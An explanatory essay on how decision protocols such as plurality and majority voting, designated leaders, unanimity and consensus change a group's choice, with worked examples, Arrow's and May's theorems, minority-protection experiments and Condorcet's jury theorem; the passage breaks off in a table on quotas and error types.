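# How Majority Vote, a Designated Leader and Consensus Change What a Group Decides

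## What a decision protocol is and what it can change

A decision protocol is the procedure by which a group reaches one choice. It sets who may speak, who may propose and vote, how much support an option needs, and what happens if no option gets that support. Every group that has to make a choice together has a protocol, though many have never written theirs down. A parliament counts votes. A jury in a serious criminal trial usually talks until all its members agree. In many companies a manager hears the team out and then chooses alone. Economists, political scientists and mathematicians study these procedures in social choice theory, which asks how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one, and in game theory, which asks how people act when the result also depends on what others do. Psychologists study them in the laboratory by changing the rule that small groups use.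 Much of this work starts from the theoretical observation that the same people, holding the same views, can make different choices under different protocols.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a study of groups of AI language models, uses "decision protocol" more narrowly, to mean the criteria that end a discussion and the way the group then reaches its final answer. The wider sense is more useful for comparing groups, because counting votes is only one of several steps that can change the result.

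### The parts of a protocol

A group's members are the people who take part in the choice, and its composition is its size and its mix of skills, interests and social identities. Someone has to propose the options that members choose among. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2005) treats this power to propose as important in legislatures. Under a closed agenda, members can vote only on a limited set of alternatives, while an open agenda lets them consider any feasible action.

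Discussion follows if the protocol allows it, though experimenters often restrict it. In one set of laboratory instructions that Ostrom reprints, participants get ten minutes to talk about anything except side payments and physical threats, and they may not look at one another's screens.

The ballot is what each member submits, which can be one name, a ranking of all the options, a list of acceptable options, or a score for each option. As Eric Pacuit notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, a ballot can express either which option a member would personally like or which one the member judges to be stronger. The ballot doesn't show which of these it expresses, and the difference matters below.

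The quota is the number of votes an option needs in order to pass. In a majority vote the quota is more than half, which is five votes in a group of nine. Unanimity is a quota equal to the whole group, so every member holds a veto. Two-thirds and three-quarters lie in between. Ostrom places the "anyone rule" at the opposite extreme from unanimity. Under this rule any one member can decide for the group, and her example is calling out emergency vehicles. A plurality vote has no quota, so the option with the most votes wins, even with less than half.

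When a protocol sets a quota, sometimes no option reaches it. The group then gets the default outcome, usually the status quo. The default is easy to overlook, but it can matter more than anything else in the protocol. Ostrom describes laboratory experiments from 1979 in which David Grether, Mark Isaac and Charles Plott had committees allocate airport landing slots under unanimity. The experimenters varied only the default. In one version everyone kept their existing slots, in another a random draw reassigned them, and in a third an outside rule took slots from those who had the most and gave them to those with few or none. The committees' allocations followed the default closely. Grether and his colleagues concluded that it "literally determines the outcomes in processes such as these". Under unanimity, each member refuses any proposal that is worse for them than the default, so a member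 who would do well without agreement has little reason to give way. Ostrom adds that very few theorists writing about unanimity had stated which default they were assuming, and she suspects that the unstated assumption drove some of their results.

### Voting, leaders and consensus

Most protocols belong to one of three families. In voting, members cast ballots and a fixed rule turns the ballots into a choice. Ballots usually count equally, though some bodies give certain members more votes, and some let the presiding officer vote only to break a tie. A member's influence weight is how much their view counts in the group's choice. It can come from formal votes, status or a persuasive manner.

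A designated leader is a member with the power to decide, or to make the proposal on which the others vote. A leader who decides can pick any feasible option and block any other. Such a leader may consult the members first, though Ostrom notes that the rule does not require it. A leader who only proposes must find an option that enough members prefer to the default.

A consensus procedure is a process of revising proposals until no member, or almost none, still objects. It differs from unanimity, though people often use the words interchangeably. Unanimity is a quota, which a group can apply to a take-it-or-leave-it proposal without any discussion. Consensus involves working on the proposal itself, and the level of agreement required varies between bodies. Makers of technical standards use the definition in the consensus entry of Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International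 Electrotechnical Commission. It requires an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments and no sustained opposition on a point of substance from any important party to the matter. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity", so a lone objector, or an objection on a minor point, need not stop a standard.

In treaty bodies, a decision passes by consensus, without a vote, if nobody makes a formal, explicit objection, according to InforMEA, the United Nations portal on environmental treaties. The presiding officer judges whether the group has reached consensus from his or her own sense of the meeting. A delegate who dislikes the text but stays silent therefore lets it pass, whereas under unanimity the same delegate could have blocked it by not voting yes. The presiding officer's judgment also gives one person some influence that does not show up in a vote count.

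### Shared aims and conflicting aims

A group faces a common-interest decision if its members would agree once they all knew the facts. They want the same result but are unsure which option gives it. Doctors choosing a treatment for one patient are close to this case. Each may hold a private signal, a piece of imperfect information that no other member has, such as a remark the patient made only to that doctor. A group faces a conflicting-interest decision if its members would still disagree after learning all the facts. Heads of department dividing a budget are an example, since each could know every figure and still want a larger share.

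A decision rule that works well when a group is looking for a correct answer can work badly when its members have competing interests, and vice versa. Suppose nine people want to know whether a bridge is safe. Each has inspected it separately and has an 80 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent and each reports only their own finding, all nine will be right about 13 percent of the time (0.8⁹). Under unanimity, a single mistaken inspector can block the correct verdict, which a majority vote would reach far more often. But if the same nine people are deciding who pays for the repairs, a majority vote lets any five push the whole bill onto the other four. Unanimity prevents this because each person has a veto.

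Letting the best-informed member decide may be a good idea if everyone in the group wants the same thing, but in a dispute over money it mostly means that this member gets what they want.

Many real decisions involve both shared goals and differing preferences. Jurors all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but they may differ over how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Members of a central bank's rate-setting committee can share an inflation target and still disagree about how much unemployment to accept to reach it.

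### How to judge a protocol

When group members have a common interest, the obvious measure is accuracy, or how often the group picks the right option. Accuracy has no clear meaning when members simply want different things. In that case, one can measure how satisfied members are with the outcome and how evenly that satisfaction is spread.

A third way to compare protocols is by the time and effort they take. Kaesberg and colleagues, summarising earlier work on human groups, say that consensus can be slow and open to vetoes, while voting is quicker but open to manipulation. However, more effort does not always lead to a better choice. In *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, Hastie and Kameda compared nine rules in a simulated environment and found that majority and plurality votes did about as well as much more laborious rules, such as averaging every member's judgement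 of every option.

Acceptance is whether the members, including those who lost, go along with the result and help to carry it out. People who dislike a choice may still accept it because they think the procedure was fair, so acceptance is not the same as satisfaction. Victor Vroom (2003), in *Educating managers for decision making and leadership*, describes a model, based on three decades of research, that helps managers decide how far to involve their teams. It covers how participation affects the quality of the decision, its implementation, the time it takes and the development of the team. According to Decision Making for Leaders, the website for the model, many high-quality decisions have failed because the organisation lacked the commitment to implement them.

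### Nine members and three options

A committee of nine must choose one of three options, A, B or C. The members rank them as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Assume sincere voting at first: each member votes as he or she would if deciding alone.

In a plurality vote, A wins with four votes, against three for C and two for B. If a majority is required, the same first choices produce no winner, because no option has five of the nine votes, and the committee gets its default outcome. If the committee holds a run-off between the two leading options, A and C, B's two supporters vote for C, which they prefer to A, and C wins by five to four.

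Pairwise votes, in which the committee compares two options at a time, give yet another result. B beats A by five to four, since everyone outside the first bloc prefers it, and B beats C by six to three. An option that beats every other in pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician and philosopher who proposed the test. Some groups have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. B also wins a Borda count, which turns rankings into points. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B gets 11 and A and C get 8 each.

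A leader with the power to decide picks his or her own favourite, so the choice depends on who the leader is. Four of the nine members would choose A, three would choose C and two would choose B. Under unanimity, the group keeps whatever the default is, because each option is the favourite of at least two members, who will veto any move away from it.

The power to propose can also change the result. Suppose C is the default and a leader who favours A has the sole right to put one proposal to a majority vote. Proposing A would lose to C by four votes to five, but proposing B would win by six to three and give the leader their second choice instead of their last. If A is the default, the same leader does best by proposing nothing, whereas someone from the bloc of three with the same sole right would propose C and win by five to four. If a proposal needed six votes, C could no longer replace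 A, but B could still replace C.

Which of the results is best depends on the yardstick.

| Group's choice | Members who get their first choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Someone who wants as many members as possible to get their favourite should prefer A, even though a majority ranks A last. B is much better for anyone who wants to avoid leaving members with their worst outcome. Both arguments treat the rankings as preferences. The rankings could instead be judgements about which of three possible diagnoses, A, B or C, is correct for one illness. If A is the true diagnosis, the plurality vote picks it and the pairwise votes do not, but nobody can tell from the ballots which diagnosis is true without knowing how good each member's judgement is.

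Members may also vote strategically rather than sincerely, choosing the vote that gives them the best outcome given how the others vote, even if it goes against their own first choice or signal. If the three members who favour C foresee that A will win the plurality vote, they can all switch to B, which then beats A, their last choice, by five to four. A member is pivotal if changing his or her vote would change the outcome, given the votes of the others. In the run-off, each of the five who voted for C is pivotal, because A would win if any one of them switched. None of the four who voted for A is pivotal.

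### How common is such a split?

The same pattern can occur in larger groups. *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate* (Miller, 1997) gives an example with 100 voters in which Labour wins a plurality vote, the Conservatives win a run-off, and the Liberals beat both other parties in pairwise votes despite having the fewest first choices.

Something very similar happened in the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Voters ranked the candidates, and officials repeatedly dropped the weakest one and passed those ballots on to the next choice, a method called instant run-off. According to FairVote's *Some Analysis of the 2009 Burlington IRV Election*, the Republican Kurt Wright had 33 percent in the first count, the Progressive Bob Kiss 29 percent and the Democrat Andy Montroll 23 percent. Kiss won the run-off and Montroll finished third. Yet Electowiki's *2009 Burlington mayoral election*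 reports that, in head-to-head comparisons using the same ballots, Montroll beat Wright by 56 to 44 percent and Kiss by 54 to 46.

Still, a four-three-two split is fragile. If one of B's two supporters switches to ranking A first, A has five first choices and wins the plurality vote, the majority vote, the run-off and every pairwise vote. The outcome can still depend on the leader's personal taste or the default, but no longer on which of those voting methods the group uses.

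Many real electorates seem to look more like this altered committee. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues took the ballots from four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates, and calculated the results by plurality, Borda count and pairwise votes. The theoretical literature, which focuses on worst cases, had led them to expect conflicting results, but the methods largely agreed, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods* recounts. Four elections in one professional body are limited evidence, and other data suggest that settings differ. All but two of the 538 American ranked-choice elections in *BallotRank* (2026) had a Condorcet winner, compared with only about 74 percent of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service.

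Protocols as different as a discussion among equals and a decision by a leader can also produce similar results. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022 on biases in foreign-policy judgement, such as taking greater risks when a choice is framed in terms of losses. Some participants decided alone. Others talked in online chatrooms, either as equals seeking a joint answer or as advisers to a leader who had the final say. Neither kind of group significantly reduced the biases that individuals showed. If most members lean the same way, changing who decides may have little effect. The committee of nine, by contrast, was divided enough for nearly every change of rule to matter.

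## Majority voting when members want different things

The committee of nine ran into trouble because it had three options. Majority voting is much easier to justify when there are only two. Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) considers groups whose members each vote for one of two options or abstain. It proves that majority voting is the only rule that always produces a result, either a win for one option or a tie, and also meets three further conditions.

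Equal treatment of members means that the result stays the same if two members swap ballots, so no member has extra weight. Equal treatment of options means that the result switches if every member switches sides, so neither option has an advantage. Positive response means that if an option is ahead or tied and one member moves towards it, that option wins. Without this condition, more and more members could move towards an option without changing the result.

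The proof starts from the fact that only the tallies matter if members count equally. Suppose that X and Y have the same number of votes and the rule makes X the winner. If everyone switches sides, Y must now win, because the rule treats the options equally. But the tallies are the same as before, so X must also win, which is a contradiction. Equal votes must therefore produce a tie. If X then gains one vote, positive response makes X the winner, and X keeps winning as its lead grows. The same likewise holds for Y, so the rule is majority voting.

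*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) gives examples of rules that break just one of the conditions. A rule that counts one member's vote twice breaks equal treatment of members. A two-thirds quota for X breaks equal treatment of options. Unanimity breaks positive response if anything short of full agreement counts as a tie. Most real groups that use unanimity instead keep the status quo when members disagree, which favours one option over the other. So a group needs a reason to favour its default outcome if it wants a quota above half, or to favour one member if it wants a leader. There may be good reasons for either.

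May's theorem allows a tie as an outcome, which is a small problem for committees with an even number of members when they have to reach a decision. Letting the chair break the tie gives one member more weight than the others, and keeping the status quo favors one option. A coin toss treats members and options equally.

May thought that his result would extend to longer lists of options, because a group could build its choice from pairwise votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this works only if the pairwise results fit together into a consistent order. He also pointed out that several rules meet May's conditions when there are more than two options. Plurality voting and the Borda count both do, and in the committee of nine they picked different winners, A and B. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) extends May's argument to the case in which each ballot can name only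 one option, and finds that plurality voting is then the only rule that meets the conditions.

### Options on a line

Majority voting also works well with many options if the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and people often have them about budgets, interest rates and speed limits.

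Suppose five members have to set a budget and their ideal figures are £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £60,000 and £100,000. In a majority vote, £30,000 beats £60,000 because the three members with the lowest ideals prefer it, and it beats £20,000 because the three with the highest ideals prefer it. The median member's ideal, £30,000, beats every other figure in the same way. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of members and single-peaked preferences along a shared line, pairwise majority votes always yield a consistent ranking with the median member's favourite at the top.

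The median member doesn't need any special skill or status, and will usually be someone else on the next issue. Extreme members gain nothing by exaggerating. If the member who wants £100,000 asks for £500,000, the median stays at £30,000, whereas the average of the five figures would rise from £44,000 to £124,000. The median also has the smallest total distance from the members' ideals, at £130,000 compared with £144,000 for the average. If each pound of distance bothers every member equally, majority voting picks the figure that causes the least dissatisfaction overall.

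Raising the quota allows budgets other than the median to survive. If a change needs four of the five votes, any existing budget between £20,000 and £60,000 survives, because at most three members want to move it in the same direction. Under unanimity, any existing budget from £10,000 to £100,000 survives. The median result also depends on members being free to propose any figure, because a leader who controls the proposals can keep the median off the ballot.

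The committee of nine fits this pattern. Its options lie on a line in the order A, B, C, and the fifth member along the line favours B, so B won every pairwise vote.

### Cycles and the order of votes

When no such line exists, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. Condorcet found this in 1785, and it can happen with only three members.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
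|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each option is also some member's last choice, which cannot happen with single-peaked preferences because the middle of three options on a line is never anyone's last choice.

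A committee in this position usually votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the winner. Member 1 can get A by having the committee vote on B and C first.

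That assumes members vote sincerely. If they know one another's rankings and the first vote is A against B, Member 1 can see that A would go on to lose to C, while B would beat C. Member 1 therefore votes for B in the first round, and B wins instead of C. The order of votes still determines the result, but now the winner is the option that would lose the first vote if everyone voted sincerely.

Cycles are especially likely when members are dividing something. Suppose three members split £90,000 by majority vote. A split of 45, 45 and 0 (in thousands) loses to one of 0, 60 and 30, because the second and third members both gain. That split loses to 40, 0 and 50, which loses to the original. However the members divide the money, two of them can always do better at the expense of the third.

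When members aren't dividing a fixed sum, cycles seem to be rarer. If each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen. Real electorates aren't random in this way, and nearly all the American ranked-choice elections in the BallotRank data had a Condorcet winner.

### Arrow's theorem

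Condorcet's cycle is a defect of one voting method, and it's natural to hope that a cleverer method would avoid it. Arrow, while still a graduate student, approached the question from the other end. He listed some modest requirements for a procedure that turns the members' rankings into a ranking for the group, and asked which procedures meet them all. In the form now standard, the requirements are:

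- The procedure works whatever rankings the members happen to hold.
- It always produces a consistent ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how the members rank X against Y, and not on their views about any other option.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

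Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all five requirements when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting fails the second because it can produce cycles, and a ranking dictated by one leader fails the last. The Borda count fails the fourth. In the committee of nine, B finished ahead of A by 11 points to 8. If the four members who rank A first move B from second place to last, no member's preference between A and B changes, but A finishes ahead of B by 8 points to 7, and C wins with 12.

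The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, take the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. I think it is safer to conclude only that no procedure can guarantee all five properties for every possible set of rankings. We can't infer from the theorem how often a given method will go wrong, or that all methods are equally bad. A group with an odd number of members and single-peaked preferences can use pairwise majority votes to satisfy every property on Arrow's list except the requirement to work for all possible rankings.

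Other ways around the theorem have drawbacks too. Dropping the fourth requirement allows the Borda count, but then members' views about a third option can reverse the order of the other two. Asking for scores instead of rankings provides more information, but the scores are useful only if a seven from one member means much the same as a seven from another, and Arrow doubted that anyone could compare people's strength of feeling in that way. Relaxing the demand for consistency helps little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if only the group's strict preferences have to be consistent, and ties need not be, every remaining procedure gives power to an inner circle, which under a unanimity rule includes everyone. The circle gets its way whenever its members agree, and each of them can veto any preference they oppose.

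### How often members get their way

With two options, these difficulties disappear and one can ask how well each rule serves an ordinary member. In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae did this by imagining someone choosing a rule before knowing which proposals will come up or which side he or she will take. Such a person might want the rule under which the group's decision most often matches his or her own view.

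If each of five members independently favours a proposed change with probability one half, a majority vote gives any one member their preferred outcome with probability 11/16, or 68.75 percent. This happens when at least two of the other four share the member's preference, which is true in 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 of the 16 equally likely ways the four can line up.

When a fixed leader decides for a group of five, the leader always agrees with the outcome and each of the other four members agrees half the time, by chance. The average rate of agreement is (1 + 4 × ½) / 5, or 60 percent.

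Under unanimity with the status quo as default, a member who opposes the change always gets his or her way. A member who favours it gets his or her way only if the other four also favour it, a probability of 1/16. Averaging the two cases gives a member a 17/32, or 53.1 percent, chance of getting his or her way. The same method gives 62.5 percent for a quota of four.

| Rule in a group of five | Average chance of agreeing with the outcome |
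|---|---|
| Majority vote (three votes) | 68.75% |
| Quota of four, status quo as default | 62.5% |
| Fixed leader | 60% |
| Unanimity, status quo as default | 53.1% |

Unanimity is barely better than a coin toss, which would score 50 percent on this measure. It still gives ordinary members a slightly higher score than a fixed leader does, because under a fixed leader everyone else scores exactly 50 percent. The advantage of majority voting shrinks as the group grows. Each member scores about 64 percent in a group of nine and 54 percent in a group of 101.

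Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that Rae's conclusion holds in general. However the votes split, majority voting gives the larger group its way, so it satisfies as many members as possible on every vote and therefore on average. The figures above depend on the 50 percent assumption and on independence, but majority voting would rank first without either.

The calculation makes three other assumptions that matter more. It assumes that blocking a change a member dislikes is worth as much to them as passing one they like. It also treats members as interchangeable, so that each can expect to be on the winning side about equally often. Members of a lasting minority bloc can't expect this. Finally, it counts how many members get their way and ignores how much they care.

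### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Suppose three of five members would each gain €2 from a change and the other two would each lose €5. A majority vote would adopt the change, although the group as a whole would lose €4. The same can happen in a referendum. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, cite Croatia's 2013 vote to define marriage as a union of a woman and a man. They suggest that the legal status of same-sex couples has a limited effect on most people's feelings but can matter enormously to the couples themselves.

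A group that knows roughly how strongly each side feels can choose a quota to match. Let G be the average gain of a member who benefits and L the average loss of a member who suffers, in a group of n. If *a* members benefit, the change is worthwhile when *a*G is greater than (n − *a*)L, or when *a* is greater than nL / (G + L). The best quota is nL / (G + L), rounded up. With gains of €2 and losses of €5 in a group of five, this is 25/7, or about 3.6, so the change should need four votes. With equal stakes the quota is three, an ordinary majority.

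The formula doesn't include the probability that a member will lose. A change that is likely to hurt many people doesn't need a higher quota for that reason, because many people will vote against it. The quota only has to correct for how much each vote matters to the person casting it, which the vote count doesn't measure.

The best quota can also be below half. If a change would bring a few members €5 each and cost the others €1 each, one vote in five should be enough. Longer library hours might be an example, since a few people have nowhere else to go and most hardly care. Raising the quota would hurt this minority, because a high quota protects whoever prefers the status quo. Grüner and his colleagues remark that political institutions often shield minorities from harmful changes but seldom let a minority push through a reform that would help it greatly.

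Another remedy is for the two losers in the example to pay each of the three supporters a little over €2 to vote no, which would cost the losers about €3 each instead of €5. Members can also trade votes across issues. Both remedies require bargaining, and in 1962 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the time and effort of reaching agreement as the main argument against very high quotas.

Majority voting can work well even when some members have more at stake than others. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, study choices in which neither option has a built-in advantage. In many such cases, majority voting gives members the highest expected benefit of any rule that treats them equally and gives them no reason to vote insincerely. In some cases where members' preferences are correlated, another rule is better for everyone.

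### Do people raise the quota when they should?

Grüner and colleagues tested whether people who can set the quota adjust it sensibly. They ran the experiment in Nuremberg in December 2015 with 130 participants in groups of five. Each participant saw 21 descriptions of a possible change, one at a time. For instance, a change might give each member a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5, with a separate draw for each person. Before learning their own stake, participants chose how many votes the change should need, from one to five.

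The experimenters then picked three of the 21 cases at random. In each case, they applied the quota that one randomly chosen group member had suggested, told each member their own gain or loss, and let the group vote. Participants started with €15 and could finish with between €3 and €27.

On average they moved the quota in the right direction, but not far enough.

| Best quota | Average quota chosen | Share choosing the best quota |
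|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.59 | 27% |
| 3 | 3.08 | 35% |
| 4 | 3.60 | 24% |
| 5 | 3.90 | 48% |

Participants varied a lot around these averages. Only one participant chose the best quota in all 21 cases, and later explained having calculated it from the expected gains and losses. About a fifth of participants tended to move the quota the wrong way.

These mistakes were expensive. If participants had always chosen the best quota and then voted in their own interest, a group would have gained €3.11 per case on average. The quotas they actually chose would have produced €1.97, or 63 percent of that, which is only slightly more than the €1.82 from a fixed majority vote. In 16 percent of choices, the participant gave extra power to the side with less at stake, and these choices caused 59 percent of the total loss.

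The probability of losing also affected the quota participants chose, though it shouldn't have. When each member stood to gain or lose €2.50, the best quota was three whatever the odds, but the average choice was 2.96 at even odds, 3.75 when losses were twice as likely as gains, and 2.45 when gains were twice as likely as losses. Participants seem to have used the quota to protect themselves against a risk that the vote itself would have dealt with.

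*Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017), an early draft, concluded that participants protected minorities too little. In the 2020 figures, too much protection was at least as common as too little. The newest version, *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2023), no longer makes that claim and reports no significant bias towards too little protection, too much protection or majority voting.

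The participants had an unusually easy task in some respects. They knew the size of the possible gains and losses, could add them up in euros, and had no stake of their own to defend when they chose the quota. A committee that sets its rules in the middle of a dispute has none of these advantages. Unlike real groups, though, the participants couldn't talk before choosing a rule.

Engelmann and Grüner (2017), in *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, made the task harder by telling people their own gain or loss before they chose the quota. A selfish participant who wants the change should then set the quota at one and vote yes, while a selfish opponent should set it at five and vote no. Either choice guarantees that person's preferred result if the experimenters select their quota.

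When gains and losses were symmetric, many participants accepted an even-handed quota although a biased one would have suited them better. When gains and losses were lopsided, a substantial share supported a supermajority to protect the minority. Groups that chose their own quota did slightly better overall than groups with a fixed majority vote. The same participants were noticeably less generous once the voting began, when most of them voted for whatever paid them more.

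## Majority voting when there is a right answer

Members of a jury, a panel of doctors or a team of nine inspectors judging whether a bridge is safe all want the correct answer, but some of them will get it wrong. Majority voting can make the group more accurate than its individual members, as long as they are right more often than not and don't all make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

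Suppose three people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3 percent. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, which adds another 44.1 percent. A majority of the three is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time.

Condorcet worked out the general case in 1785, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give it in modern form. Take an odd number of members, n, each of whom is right with probability p, and let m be the smallest majority, (n + 1)/2. The probability that the majority is right is

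P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k members are right.

| Each member is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |

Adding members two at a time shows why larger groups do better. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing majority is ahead by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. When they do change it, the odds that they overturn a wrong decision rather than a right one are p to 1 − p, where p is each member's chance of being right. If members are right 70 percent of the time, new pairs correct seven decisions for every three they spoil. So accuracy keeps rising with size and approaches certainty.

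When each member is right less than half the time, adding pairs of members spoils more decisions than it corrects. Nine people who are each right 40 percent of the time do worse than one of them would alone, and a very large group of such people is almost sure to be wrong. When each member is right slightly more than half the time, larger groups do better, but the gains are slow. A group of 101 members who are each right 55 percent of the time gets about 84 percent of its decisions right.

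Members don't have to be equally able. Shapley and Grofman say that if abilities are spread evenly around an average, that average can be used as p. But a group with very unequal abilities may do better to defer to its best member. If two members are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of the best two alone.

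### Shared mistakes

A secret ballot does not make votes independent. Two jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they both believed the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists many common causes that can influence votes, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room. These causes usually push people in the same direction, so if one member is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too.

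In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that the facts of a case affect jurors' votes only through the evidence. Adding jurors evens out differences in how people read the evidence, but it can't correct the evidence itself. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror will see the same misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, which is usually below 100 percent.

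Suppose the evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, and each member reads it correctly 70 percent of the time. A single member is then right in 66 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

| Group size | Majority right, shared evidence | Majority right, independent members who are each right 66% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 9 | 82% | 84% |
| 101 | 90% | more than 99% |

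Shared evidence barely reduces the accuracy of the committee of nine, whose errors still come mainly from members misreading the evidence. In the group of 101, shared evidence causes nearly all the remaining errors, so adding another thousand members would not help. An organisation in this position should look for new sources of information instead.

If members don't influence one another, their votes are independent once we hold all the common causes fixed. But Condorcet's other assumption, that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, then fails in cases where the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the claim that huge groups are infallible is untenable. The more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable can survive on a weaker assumption, which is roughly that circumstances that help people judge well are at least as common as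 circumstances that mislead them to the same degree.

When votes are correlated in certain ways, a larger jury can be less accurate than a smaller one. Kaniovski (2008) proves in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that, for one model of positively correlated votes, accuracy can fall as a jury grows to a certain size and then rise as it grows further.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect, because when one member is wrong, the others are more likely to be right and can outvote that member. Shapley and Grofman imagine three advisers, one of whom is always wrong, though nobody knows which. Each of the other two is right 90 percent of the time, independently. An adviser picked at random is right only 60 percent of the time, but the majority is right whenever both good advisers are, which is 81 percent of the time. With three independent advisers who were each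 right 60 percent of the time, the majority would be right only 64.8 percent of the time. If all three advisers in the example agree, they must be wrong, because one of them always is.

### Is a large majority a sign of a right answer?

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a larger majority is more likely to be right. Suppose the two answers are equally likely beforehand and each of nine independent members is right 70 percent of the time. A five-to-four majority is then right 70 percent of the time, a six-to-three majority 93 percent, and a seven-to-two majority nearly 99 percent. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the margin matters, and a five-to-four result is no more reliable than one member's opinion.

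Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, checked how far real majorities follow this pattern. They collected nine sets of two-way decisions with known correct answers and estimated how accuracy rose with the share of people in the majority. They also estimated how accurate a unanimous crowd would be.

| Decisions | Who decided | Estimated ceiling |
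|---|---|---|
| Was a beep or light longer than a standard? | 19 laboratory participants, many trials each | 100% |
| Is a skin lesion cancerous? | 40 dermatologists | 100% |
| Trivia questions | Up to 33 people per question | 100% |
| American professional football games | 45 fans | 82% |
| Australian football games | 29 newspaper pundits | 78% |
| American college basketball games | 98 online participants | 73% |
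| Which football player will score more fantasy points? | 6 to 129 experts | 59% |
| Roulette bets | Casino players | 50% |
| Guessing symbols "sent" by telepathy | Radio listeners in the 1930s | 50% |

The dermatologists' majorities came closest to the expected pattern, becoming more accurate as they grew. If 80 percent of the dermatologists judged a lesion to be cancerous, there was a 70 to 95 percent chance that it was. In judgements of duration, even slim majorities were almost always right. But most of these majorities were each based on around 228 judgements, so a share of 55 percent meant a lead of more than 20 votes.

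On trivia questions, slim majorities were right less than half the time. An evenly divided crowd was right less than 40 percent of the time, and a majority had to reach about 65 percent to be right half the time. Lee and Lee suspect the cause is trick questions, which exploit false beliefs that many people share. A team that splits 55 to 45 on such a quiz would do better to give the minority's answer.

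The sports predictions seem to fit Dietrich and List's model, in which everyone relies on the same incomplete evidence. Nobody can know before a game who will be injured in it, so the outcome is still quite uncertain even when all the fans agree. The fantasy football experts agreed almost unanimously on most comparisons, yet their majorities did no better than chance until about 80 percent of them agreed. Lee and Lee think this is consistent with herding, in which forecasters follow one another's picks.

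These nine cases show that the size of a majority means little without some idea where its members got their opinions. They can't show how common each pattern is, because Lee and Lee chose them to cover a wide range of possibilities.

### The quota and the two kinds of error

The discussion so far has treated the two possible answers alike. Often, though, one answer is to make a change and the other is to leave things as they are. A group can then adopt a wrong change or reject a right one. Requiring more votes for a change makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

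In an example group of nine, members vote independently and sincerely, each voting for a right change with probability 0.7 and for a wrong one with probability 0.3.

| Quota | Adopts a wrong change | Rejects a right change | Best quota if adopting a wrong change is this many times as costly as rejecting a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.0% | 2.5% | 0.08 to 0.43 |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.43 to 2.3 |
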